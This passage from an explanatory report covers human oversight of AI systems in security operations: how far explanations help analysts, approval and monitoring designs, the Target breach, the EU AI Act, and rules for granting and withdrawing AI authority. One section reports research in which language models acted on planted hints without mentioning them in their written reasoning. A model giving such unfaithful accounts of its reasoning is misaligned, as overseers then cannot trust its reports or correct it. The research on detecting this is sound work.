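| LSAT | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| LSAT | Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

On the puzzles, the explanation seems to have made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, although the differences could be due to chance. On the LSAT questions, the language model's explanations helped both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. People who saw them got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 60% for the AI alone. They still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. The groups were small, and Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for corrected mistakes and overall accuracy, so one set may be a copying error.

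The two tasks may differ because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, so a careful reader can find the step that doesn't follow. A verbal description of a pattern in a picture is harder to check. If so, "The Singapore session created a forwarding rule" should help an analyst more than "The user's behaviour is unusual", provided the claim links to the log entry.

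Earlier research supports this. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources they could check reduced over-reliance. Showing analysts similar past cases might also help. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments in which examples were the only kind of explanation that improved overall performance. But in the 2024 study mentioned earlier, explanations with examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR, so a SOC should test examples before relying on them.

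### Whether a written rationale is accurate

A model's explanation can persuade an analyst and cite true facts without describing how the model reached its decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies every factor that influenced the decision and correctly describes how those factors led to it.

To test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, some researchers add a hint to the question, such as a suggestion that the answer is B. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites experiments published in 2023 and 2025 in which models acted on such hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning. Other researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't using that part of the reasoning.

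The results vary. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which models trained to reason before answering were much more faithful than other models, but the comparison used only one kind of hint. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, but models can also keep writing long after reaching an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) also describes a stronger link between reasoning and answer on harder problems, but calls faithfulness a highly unstable signal overall. The reasoning a model writes during a long investigation may therefore be a better guide to its verdict than a few sentences about an easy alert.

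In a SOC, the hint might be the severity label that the SIEM attached to the alert. To test whether the label affects the verdict, the SOC can rerun 50 old alerts, changing only the label from low to high. Suppose the verdict changes on 12 of them, but the rationale mentions the label on only three. On the other nine, the analyst would read about distances and devices even though the label had changed the verdict. Because verdicts can also change between identical runs, the SOC should run each version several times.

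An unfaithful rationale may still be useful to an analyst. If the mailbox really has a new forwarding rule, the rule is a sign of theft whether or not the model used it to reach its verdict. An unfaithful rationale is a bigger problem for an executive who has to tell a regulator why the system locked out 40 employees, because she may repeat reasons that had nothing to do with the lockout. In Darktrace's survey, 88% of respondents were confident that they could explain AI outputs to business decision-makers and regulators. If they meant passing on the model's own rationale, their confidence may be misplaced. A log of the data the system read and the actions it took is more reliable, but it doesn't show why the model gave its verdict.

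### A test for explanations

A SOC can find out whether explanations help by changing what analysts see in the planted-case test described earlier. The software shows the verdict alone in half the cases, chosen at random, and the verdict with the system's original explanation in the rest. The organiser then counts how often analysts accept right and wrong verdicts. The table gives invented results for three explanations.

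| What analysts saw | Accepted right verdicts | Accepted wrong verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Verdict and explanation A | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Verdict and explanation B | 85% | 25% | 60 points |
| Verdict and explanation C | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

Only explanation B helps analysts tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Explanation A makes them agree more, and explanation C makes them agree less. The gap between the two rates is a rough measure because it must shrink as both approach 100%, so the organiser should always report the rates as well.

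Choosing between explanations by overall accuracy would lead a SOC to pick the wrong one. If 900 of 1,000 verdicts are right, analysts make 780 correct decisions with the verdict alone, 860 with explanation A and 840 with explanation B. Explanation A scores higher only because analysts agree with the system more often and the system is usually right. Accepting every verdict would produce 900 correct decisions, so by this measure the SOC would do better without an analyst. Compared with B, explanation A leads analysts to accept 45 more right verdicts and 25 more wrong ones. B is therefore better if accepting a wrong verdict does more than 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

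The test needs many wrong verdicts. If analysts judge 60 with explanation B and 60 without, the margin of error on its 15-point improvement is about 17 points. With 200 of each, the margin falls to about 9 points, but each analyst on a team of 12 would have to judge about 33 wrong verdicts. A vendor can spread the work across many customers' analysts, so a buyer should ask the vendor for both acceptance rates, preferably with missed attacks and false alarms counted separately.

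The organiser can have executives repeat the earlier prediction exercise before and after they read the vendor's account of how the system works, and ask each time which actions they would let it take on its own. If an executive's guesses are no closer to the real error rates after reading, but she would now let the system lock accounts on its own, the explanation has increased her trust without improving her knowledge of how often the system is wrong.

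## Setting up human oversight

An explanation helps only if an analyst has the time to read it and the authority to act on it. Both depend on how the SOC arranges oversight. A person can approve each action before the system takes it, watch the system work and stop it when something looks wrong, or check a sample of its actions afterwards.

Human approval seems to be the most common arrangement. Strike48 surveyed 534 security and IT leaders in Britain, Canada and the United States for a report on the second half of 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 47% had people carry out AI agents' actions or approve them in advance, 23% let agents act within set limits, and 30% allowed high or full autonomy. But many teams have no agreed way of checking what AI produces. About four in five practitioners in the 2026 SANS SOC Survey used AI or machine-learning tools, but only about a third of their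 teams had a defined workflow with consistent validation, according to Help Net Security's *The SOC's visibility gap comes down to staffing* (2026).

### Approval, monitoring and sampling

| | Approval before each action | Monitoring with power to interrupt | Review of a sample afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the overseer must know | The facts of the case and the harm the action could do | What normal activity looks like and how to stop the system | How to establish the right answer, including for alerts the system closed |
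| How fast they must act | Before the attack spreads | Before a fault affects many people | Within hours or days |
| How failure shows | A growing queue, or approvals within seconds | A burst of calls from locked-out employees | The same mistake repeated for days before anyone finds it |

Before approving a lock on an account flagged for impossible travel, an analyst needs to see the evidence behind the alert, not just a "Lock account?" prompt. Requiring approval also doesn't catch missed attacks, because the system proposes no action for the analyst to review when it wrongly classifies a sign-in as harmless.

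Someone who monitors the system looks for patterns, such as 50 account locks in an hour when five are normal, instead of judging each case. If a fault makes the system lock ten accounts a minute and she needs 15 minutes to notice and stop it, 150 people lose access. An hourly cap on locks gives her more time. She must be free to stop the system without finding the CISO first, and she needs to know whether stopping it also unlocks the accounts. The SOC should practise stopping the system and working without it, because an attacker might provoke a burst of false alarms to get it switched off.

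Sampling takes less time but finds individual mistakes late or never. Suppose the system takes 200 actions a day and 1% of them are wrong. A reviewer who investigates 20 at random has a 19% chance of finding a wrong one each day, and a 65% chance over five days. If the error rate rose to 10%, the daily chance would be about 90%. Sampling can therefore reveal that a system has become much worse, but it doesn't protect against a single disastrous action, so it suits actions that staff can undo. The sample should also include alerts the system closed, because employees will report accounts locked by mistake, but a missed attack can go unnoticed.

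### Two hundred approvals a day

If the system proposes 200 actions a day and each takes five minutes to review, the SOC needs nearly 17 analyst hours a day, which is more than two full shifts without breaks or other work. If the SOC can spare one analyst for four hours, she has 72 seconds for each proposal.

A SOC with enough staff for the day as a whole can still have too few at busy times. One analyst on approval duty can review 12 proposals an hour. If 120 of the 200 arrive during an eight-hour working day, 15 arrive each hour, and 24 are waiting by the end of the day. The last of these waits two hours for a decision. Attacks make this worse because they produce alerts in bursts. If malware spreads and triggers 60 proposals at once, the analyst needs five hours to review them all. CrowdStrike found that intruders take an average of 29 minutes to reach a second system, and in that time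 the analyst can finish five reviews.

Two hundred proposals a day is a realistic figure. Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security operations, paid the Ponemon Institute for a survey in which the average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day and seven people to handle them. According to TechSpective's *Your SOC is investigating less than half its alerts every day* (2026), teams investigated 37% of their alerts. That is about 229 alerts per person per day, or roughly two minutes each if all seven people work an eight-hour day and do nothing else. If an AI system proposed an action on one alert in twenty, it would make about 217 proposals a day, and reviewing each for five minutes would take almost a third of the team's time.

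Security leaders already complain about this kind of delay. For Swimlane's *The Perception Gap* (2026), Sapio Research surveyed 500 IT and security decision-makers at American and British companies with at least 1,000 employees. Decision-making and approvals were the most common bottleneck, named by 44%, ahead of investigation and analysis at 39%. Darktrace similarly warns that human confirmation delays the response, tires analysts and leaves gaps when the team is busy or absent. Both companies sell automation, so they have an interest in making approval look burdensome. Approving everything does take a lot of time, but a SOC can shorten each review without giving up approval. If one screen showed all the evidence and cut the review to two minutes, 200 proposals would take under seven hours.

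### When approval becomes a formality

A near-total approval rate can be a warning sign, depending on how accurate the system is. If ten of every 100 proposed locks are wrong and analysts approve 99, they approve at least nine wrong ones. If only one in 200 is wrong, analysts who approve 99% may be reviewing them carefully.

A very short review time can show that an analyst didn't check the evidence. If opening the travel calendar and the device record takes at least 40 seconds, an analyst who approved a lock after six seconds can't have opened both. She may have had a good reason, such as having just handled a related alert, so the manager should look at the median time for each kind of action. Comparing quiet and busy periods also helps. If the median falls from three minutes to 20 seconds whenever more than 30 proposals are waiting, the workload is probably the cause, and telling analysts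 to be more careful won't fix it.

The strongest sign that review is failing is that reviewers approve planted errors, such as a proposal to lock the account of an employee whose trip to Singapore is in the calendar. If they approve eight of ten such proposals, their approval offers little protection, however thorough it looks in the records. Microsoft's phishing trial suggests that this can happen even when analysts aren't tired, since those who saw the agent's verdicts accepted about half of the wrong ones.

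### Whether adding a person improves results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Many organisations nonetheless assume that a person and an AI system together will do better than either alone.

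The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One experiment they cite used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
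| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, a SOC should ask for its analysts' approval where they outperform the system, perhaps on alerts that depend on knowing the company's habits, and be wary of asking for it where they don't.

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, so there is much less evidence for the second figure. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents'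 work, and they warn that the agents may have missed studies or copied numbers wrongly. Still, the two analyses reach the same conclusion and share almost no studies.

Neither analysis shows that human oversight is useless. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. That resembles approval, so the analysis provides little evidence about monitoring or sampling. An average is also a poor measure of protection against rare disasters. Suppose a system working alone gets 95 of 100 decisions right, and one of its five mistakes is isolating the payroll server. If adding a reviewer prevents that mistake but reduces the number of correct decisions to 93, the organisation may still be far better off.

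Dividing the work between people and AI may produce better results than having a person check everything. In the newer analysis, human-AI combinations did better when each handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments could explain the difference. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain could easily have been due to chance.

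A SOC could divide its 200 daily actions by how much harm they might do. Suppose 150 are account locks, 40 are laptop isolations and 10 affect servers. The system could lock accounts immediately, with an analyst investigating 15 of the locks afterwards, and isolate laptops up to a set limit while someone monitors the total. Analysts would approve only the server actions. At 15 minutes per case, the sampling and approvals would take 6 hours 15 minutes. Reviewing all 200 actions at five minutes each would take nearly 17 hours and leave a third as much time for each server decision.

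### Keeping the skills that oversight needs

Oversight also depends on analysts who can tell when the system is wrong, and many of them learned to do so from the repetitive work that AI now does. Help Net Security's *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder to get* (2026) describes junior analysts working through the same phishing lures dozens of times until they know what normal looks like.

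In August and September 2026, Swimlane surveyed 500 security professionals and leaders at American and British organisations that already used AI. Of these, 24% said AI had limited their ability to build skills, a figure sometimes misreported as a share of SOC analysts. According to TechCentral.ie's *SOC staff generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain*, 62% said AI was helping them develop their skills. Both answers could be accurate, because a senior analyst with more time for complex investigations may be learning faster while a new one has fewer simple cases to learn from. The published figures don't separate senior analysts from new ones.

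Managers are unlikely to notice the problem from job satisfaction, which had improved for 91% of respondents who said AI limited their skills and 92% of those who said it helped. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* reports that 92% of respondents were confident that they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. Swimlane didn't test whether they could, and the phishing trial suggests that some of that confidence is misplaced.

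The loss may take years to show because today's senior analysts learned the work before AI took it over. Employers can put it off by recruiting people trained elsewhere. The SANS Institute reports that organisations are hiring experienced professionals instead of developing junior staff, which they can't all do for long. Meanwhile, 42% of the leaders in Strike48's survey said they were retraining Tier 1 analysts to supervise agents, so some of those analysts will supervise work they have hardly done themselves.

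A SOC can maintain its analysts' skill at judging alerts by having each of them handle some without seeing the system's verdict, for example ten a month. With 12 analysts, that provides 120 independent judgements a month to compare with the system's. A fall in the analysts' unaided accuracy over a year would be better evidence of lost skill than a survey. New analysts need many more of these cases, and a senior colleague to go through their mistakes with them.

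### The Target breach of 2013

The breach at the American retailer Target is a well-documented case of people keeping a decision that software could have made. Six months before the attack, Target had begun installing a $1.6 million malware detection tool from the security company FireEye. The tool ran incoming files on virtual computers and raised an alert if their behavior looked malicious. It could also delete malware automatically. A team in Bangalore monitored the alerts around the clock and passed suspicious ones to Target's SOC in Minneapolis.

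This timeline follows the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report that draws on press accounts and expert analyses.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2013 | Attackers enter Target's network, reportedly with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor |
| 15–28 November | They test card-stealing malware on a small number of cash registers |
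| About 28 November | Target's Symantec antivirus software detects malicious behaviour on a server |
| 30 November | The malware is on most registers. The attackers install more malware to move the data out, and FireEye raises alerts about the same server |
| 2 December | They install an updated version, FireEye raises more alerts, and card data starts to leave |
| 12 December | The US Justice Department warns Target |
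| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malware |
| 19 December | Target announces the theft of about 40 million card records |
| 10 January 2014 | Target announces that the thieves also took personal details of up to 70 million customers |

Target's security team had switched off automatic deletion, according to two people who audited FireEye's performance after the breach and spoke to Bloomberg Businessweek (2014). The Senate staff took this claim from the magazine, so their report doesn't independently confirm it. The Senate staff also wrote that the security team didn't react to the alerts. Target disputed that, at least in part, and its spokeswoman said the team had evaluated the activity and "determined that it did not warrant immediate follow up", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*.

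Some see Target's credit card breach as a case of costly distrust. Two people familiar with Target's security operations told Bloomberg Businessweek that staff may still have viewed FireEye with some scepticism, although Target had tested it for months. FireEye's alerts carried its most urgent rating, according to a person consulted on the investigation, and they arrived before any card data left the network. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who quotes the magazine's account at length in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (2014), thought the attack was preventable and blamed Target's incident response. By 1 February, Target had spent $61 million responding to the breach. Its profit for the holiday quarter fell 46% from a year earlier, though the breach may not explain all of that.

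Others see reasonable caution with a new tool. Two experts with experience of FireEye told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the vast majority of its customers switched off automatic deletion, because the tool was known for mistaking harmless data for malware and could halt email and web traffic, which a retailer in its busiest season had good reason to avoid. The alert's generic name, "malware.binary", gave staff little information, and the experts guessed that Target received hundreds like it every day. Target referred only to a "vast number of technical events" each week, according to the Associated Press' *Target acknowledges it didn't take immediate action on cyber breach alert* (2014). The Senate staff also accepted that the team could have taken the alert for a false positive if the system often raised alarms.

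Both readings are partly right because Target made two decisions. It switched off automatic deletion, which was common practice and easy to defend. But people then had to remove malware quickly, and Target doesn't seem to have made sure that they would. Bombardier Aerospace's CISO, who also used FireEye, told Bloomberg Businessweek that security teams typically want to make the final decision, but this puts pressure on them to find and neutralise infected computers fast. The manager of Target's SOC had left in October, and the post was apparently vacant.

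Automatic deletion might not have stopped the theft, because the attackers were already inside the network and could have tried again with different malware. A prompt response would probably have limited it. After the Justice Department's warning, Target took three days to confirm the breach and remove most of the malware. At the same speed, a response to the alerts of 30 November would have ended the theft on 3 December, about a day after data began to leave rather than nearly two weeks after. That may be optimistic, because the authorities had the stolen data as proof and the SOC had only an alert. We also know about these alerts because they turned out to be real, and companies that switched off deletion without suffering a breach didn't make the news.

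### Who answers for a delegated decision

Swimlane's CISO told Infosecurity Magazine that "accountability still belongs with people". Each person should be accountable for what they control. The executive who lets the system lock accounts should answer for that permission, its limits and the staff needed to oversee it. The operational manager should answer for how the oversight runs, including whether reviews keep up with the queue and whether anyone investigates the sample.

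An analyst should be held responsible for an approval only if she had the time, evidence and authority to refuse it. If she had 72 seconds and couldn't open the travel calendar, whoever designed the job that way is responsible for the mistake. She is responsible if she had ten minutes and didn't look. The vendor should answer for defects under its contract, but the buyer is still responsible for deciding where to use the product.

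One person should also be responsible for any decision to withhold authority. Bloomberg Businessweek attributes the decision to turn off automatic malware deletion to Target's "security team" rather than to a person who could have been asked how quickly staff would remove malware by hand. An executive who insists on approval for every action has accepted the resulting delays and should answer for them.

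For each action it delegates, the organisation can write down the conditions and limits, the name of the person responsible, who may stop the system, how staff will review it and when to reconsider the delegation. Its logs should also record what evidence the approver opened and for how long. Otherwise, after an incident, a log entry reading "approved by analyst" will look like a considered judgement even if the analyst was clicking through 200 approvals.

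The executive responsible should see these figures regularly. In Swimlane's survey, 67% of C-suite leaders said they were very confident in AI's outputs, compared with 21% of managers. An executive who relies on her own impression may fund too little oversight.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act* reproduces the wording). The high-risk category covers listed uses, such as recruitment, and AI in certain regulated products. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. With narrow exceptions, nobody may act on a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, until two people have verified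 it separately.

The Act also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. This is a modest requirement, because an analyst who knows about the bias can still approve a wrong lock at the end of a long shift. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that by focusing on providers, the Act doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a SOC, the employer controls much of that context, including the length of the queue. A specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

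These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page now incorporates. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

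Most SOC tools will probably fall outside Article 14 even then. Annex III includes AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but under recital 55 of the Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but are not binding, so recital 55 strongly supports an exemption without guaranteeing it.

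The word "solely" matters because a tool may have other uses that count as high-risk. Annex III also covers AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A company should therefore take legal advice before passing the system's record of an employee's unusual sign-ins to the manager who writes her appraisal.

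## Widening and withdrawing AI authority

A decision to let the system lock accounts goes out of date as the vendor updates the model, the company changes its VPN, and analysts stop checking verdicts that have been right for months. The organisation therefore needs rules for widening the system's authority over an action when its record on that action improves, and for withdrawing it when the record gets worse. People's trust should follow the same record, but it often depends more on how convenient the system is.

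In Strike48's survey of 534 security leaders, 57% named proven accuracy in their own environment over time as a requirement for trusting an agent to act autonomously, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That was the most common answer, followed by a full audit trail (53%), limits that software enforces (46%), a precisely defined scope for each agent (44%) and a reliable way to undo any action (40%). These conditions are sensible, but to apply them a SOC has to decide how accurate the system must be, and over how many cases.

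### A sequence for account lockouts

The table gives a sequence for one action, locking an account after an impossible-traveller alert. It assumes a large company where the system would lock about 100 accounts a month. All the figures are invented, and an organisation would replace them with its own.

| Step up | Condition | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| From shadow mode to advising | Of 100 locks the system would have made, at least 40 were thefts. It also flags at least 90 of 100 staged or replayed thefts. | Operational manager |
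| From advising to locking after approval | Analysts reject at least 30 of 40 planted recommendations to lock an honest employee's account. | Operational manager |
| From approval to locking at once, with an analyst reviewing every lock | Of the latest 200 proposed locks, at least 75 were thefts. In 20 practice lockouts, staff restore at least 19 accounts within 40 minutes. Software stops the system after ten locks in an hour. | CISO |
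| From reviewing every lock to reviewing a sample | Of the latest 400 locks, no more than 10 were wrong. | CISO |

A count of 40 thefts in 100 has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true share is probably above 30%. A share above 30% justifies locking an account under any of the earlier cost estimates for the threshold rule.

The second condition tests whether analysts reject mistaken locks, because requiring their approval protects employees only if they do. Some teams will fail this test. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts caught only about half of the wrong ones.

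The third step exposes employees to mistakes before an analyst sees them, so this step depends on how quickly staff can unlock an account and how many accounts the system can lock before it stops.

The last step, ending review, is much harder to justify because it saves only the analyst's time. At the earlier costs, reviewing a lock costs $20 and saves $400 if the lock is wrong, since the employee gets back in sooner. Reviewing every lock is worthwhile as long as more than one in 20 is wrong. This assumes that analysts and the help desk demand the same proof of identity, so neither is more likely to let a thief back in. A system that is right about half the time is accurate enough to lock accounts immediately, but its error rate is far too high to stop reviewing its locks. Ten wrong locks in 400 is 2.5%, low enough to be fairly sure that the true rate is below 5%.

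Moving slowly also costs money. If 46 of the first 100 proposed locks were thefts, locking all 100 accounts immediately would have saved $230,000, less $10,800 for the 54 wrong locks. The company gives up that net saving every month it leaves locking to analysts. It should therefore run the planted cases and practice lockouts while the system is still in shadow mode. It can also skip the approval stage if the system already meets the conditions for locking accounts immediately, because those conditions don't depend on analysts catching mistakes.

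A good record on locking accounts does not justify letting the system isolate laptops or close alerts. Each of those actions needs its own sequence for widening the system's authority.

### When to take authority away

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The system locks ten accounts in an hour | Every lock needs approval until someone finds the cause |
| Fewer than 10 of a batch of 50 locks were thefts | Every lock needs approval |
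| Three employees in a week wait more than 40 minutes for release | Every lock needs approval until staff release accounts faster |
| Three of a sample of 20 unreviewed locks were wrong | An analyst reviews every lock again |
| An attacker has manipulated a verdict | The system returns to shadow mode until the red team can't repeat the trick |
| The model, its instructions or its data sources change | The new version starts in shadow mode |

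A good trigger rarely goes off while the system is working properly and usually goes off when it isn't. Suppose the trigger is fewer than 10 thefts in a batch of 50 locks. If 40% of locks still involve thefts, it will go off less than once in a thousand batches. If the share has fallen to 15%, it will go off about 79% of the time.

Any analyst on shift should be able to reduce the system's authority by one step, but only the person who approved that step should be able to restore it. At the rates above, a needless eight-hour pause costs about $2,500 on average, because some thefts have to wait for an analyst. A fault that stays just under the hourly cap could lock out about 70 employees in the same eight hours and cost $14,000.

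After a model update, the old record covers only the previous version. Replaying the 100 staged thefts shows within a day whether the new version misses more of them, and two weeks in shadow mode shows whether it would lock out more honest employees. The new version can take over if it flags at least 90 of the staged thefts, if at least 20 of its first 50 proposed locks involve thefts, and if someone has looked into every theft that only the old version caught. Until then, the old version can keep its authority if the vendor still offers it. If the vendor replaces the model without warning, every lock should need approval until the new version passes. Buyers should ask for advance notice of updates and the right to stay on a fixed version for a few months.

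A first year might go like this. In January, 46 of the 100 accounts the system proposes locking turn out to be stolen, and it flags 93 of 100 staged thefts, so in February it starts advising analysts. They reject only 22 of 40 planted errors and miss the rest mostly because the travel calendar is in a different program. The manager adds the calendar to the alert screen, analysts reject 31 of 40 new errors in March, and in April the system starts preparing locks for approval. By June it is accurate enough to lock accounts immediately, but in practice lockouts staff restore only 14 of 20 accounts in time because the help desk closes at night. The CISO pays for night cover, repeats the practice lockouts and allows immediate locks from July.

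One morning in September, a VPN change causes ten account locks before nine o'clock, and the software stops the system. Analysts unlock the accounts, add the VPN's new addresses to the system and test it again in shadow mode. Immediate locking resumes two weeks later. In November the vendor offers a new model. It flags 91 of the 100 staged thefts, just enough, but misses seven that the old version caught. Five of those used the same method, so the CISO keeps the old version while the vendor investigates. In December, about half of the latest 400 locks prove wrong, and analysts continue to review every one.

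### How trust grows in working SOCs

Researchers haven't yet followed a SOC through a sequence like this, but they have recorded how analysts' use of AI changes when it is optional. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. Daily queries rose from fewer than 10 in the first few months to more than 30 in early 2024. Eleven analysts accounted for much of the growth, and most of the others used the model only occasionally.

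Only about 4% of the queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Analysts mostly asked GPT-4 to explain commands (31%) or improve their writing (22%). Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to keep the decision themselves. That may be right, but GPT-4 had no access to the SOC's systems, so it lacked many of the facts needed to judge an alert. When it explained commands, it also often pointed out suspicious behaviour, so analysts got part of a verdict without asking for one.

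Thirteen analysts stopped using the model within two months, nine of them without any sign of frustration. Of the other four, one stopped after two wrong answers in a row and another after the model refused a request. Two analysts kept using it for months despite errors. The study didn't measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell whether stopping or continuing was the better choice. CSIRO, the Australian research agency, took part and plans a follow-up using two years of data and analysts' own accounts, according to its *AI cybersecurity study*.

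*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly what made analysts at a university SOC willing to rely on an AI system. Two doctoral students working there as analysts built an AI companion that reads a ticket, searches the SOC's logs and drafts a report. The study compared these drafts with the final reports that six experienced analysts filed on 108 tickets. The companion had read-only access, so its mistakes could waste time but not lock an account.

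At first analysts hardly used the companion. Its drafts described search results in words, and analysts wouldn't accept these descriptions even when they were correct. One insisted on repeating the searches by hand. The students then had the software attach a screenshot of each source page, which the language model could not have made up. Analysts used the companion on three tickets in the month before this change and on 105 in the two months after. In the last four weeks of the study, they used it on 48% of all tickets.

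The screenshots were probably not the only reason. Analysts could also write their own instructions for the companion, and they reused far more of its drafts when they did. The median similarity between draft and final report was 98.2% with their own instructions and 69.8% with the original ones. But the analysts who wrote instructions may have liked the companion more to begin with.

Analysts often accepted the companion's research without accepting its judgement. They kept at least some of its text on 91% of tickets, but agreed with its verdict on 67% and kept its recommendation on 69%. The companion marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those involved the same kind of network tunnel, which analysts knew was ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices.

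When the companion named a suspicious web address that appeared in none of its sources, an analyst caught the error by asking where the address had come from. In another case, the companion wrongly reported malware on a computer because the alert had mentioned that malware as background. Screenshots don't prevent this kind of mistake, because they can show a genuine page about the malware that has nothing to do with the computer.

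Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the concern that analysts will trust AI too much. However, one analyst said towards the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The evidence for their view is also limited because nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets. In all seven cases where the companion's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "harmless", the analyst's verdict stood. Banstola and colleagues considered one of these a clear error by the companion and the other six matters of judgement. They could have mistaken an analyst's wrongful dismissal of an attack for healthy scepticism.

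*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) reports similar caution at a multinational company, where two doctoral students spent six months building language-model tools with the security team. The 18 participants treated the output as provisional. They wanted output that they could inspect quickly, that stayed stable across similar questions, and that saved more effort than it took to check.

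One of the tools, which wrote log searches, did poorly while it relied on the vendor's examples. Analysts used it more after the SOC director told them to contribute examples from their own work. Another tool looked for computers that had stopped reporting to the security platform. Analysts kept running it partly by hand because the company's AI governance team had not approved the automatic access it needed, so more trust among analysts would not have given it more authority.

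Earlier research that Hahn and colleagues cite found that security experts prefer to build trust gradually by delegating low-risk tasks, which supports limiting AI to advice at first. However, neither field study measured whether analysts' reliance matched the tools' accuracy. The two studies also share two researchers, and in both, the tools' developers helped judge how well analysts received them.

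### Coding agents and approval

Anthropic has published data on how people's oversight of its coding agent, Claude Code, changes with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

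*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, says the gradual change suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". It adds that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may simply have changed the settings to suit themselves. Users the agent disappointed may also have given up long before their 750th session.

The rise in interruptions could mean that experienced users watch for trouble instead of checking each step, as someone monitoring a SOC system would. But some of the rise may come from the change of settings, because a user who approves every action can refuse a bad one when the agent asks and has less need to interrupt. Developers also tend to find out quickly when code doesn't run, whereas an analyst may never learn that the system dismissed a real attack.

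### Why more use doesn't show that trust is justified

In Strike48's survey of 534 leaders, 74% said they had deployed agents in their SOC, and 30% of teams gave them high or full autonomy. Among teams with a single use for agents, 42% distrusted the output, compared with 14% of teams with several uses. This difference alone does not establish that experience teaches people to trust agents.

The same figures could appear even if no team ever changed its mind. About 49% of respondents had several uses, which leaves 25% with one if both figures are shares of the whole sample. Of every 100 respondents, about 57 would then have agents they trust, and 17 would have agents they distrust. If three-quarters of the trusting teams and two-fifths of the distrusting ones had added more uses, the survey would show almost exactly these results.

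Strike48's co-founder, Tim Leehealey, gave Infosecurity Magazine another explanation. He said most teams start with one agent and one long set of instructions, which fails on a real queue of alerts. The teams that reach autonomy, he said, split the work into narrow jobs with fixed steps. If so, the teams with one use may be right to distrust a poor system. Strike48 sells agents, so it benefits if customers blame bad results on how they set their agents up.

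Even if using agents did make people trust them, the survey couldn't show that the trust was warranted, because it didn't measure how often the agents were wrong. A team might trust its agents because they work well or because nobody has noticed the attacks they dismissed. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same teams over time and record both how much each team trusts its agents and how often those agents are wrong.

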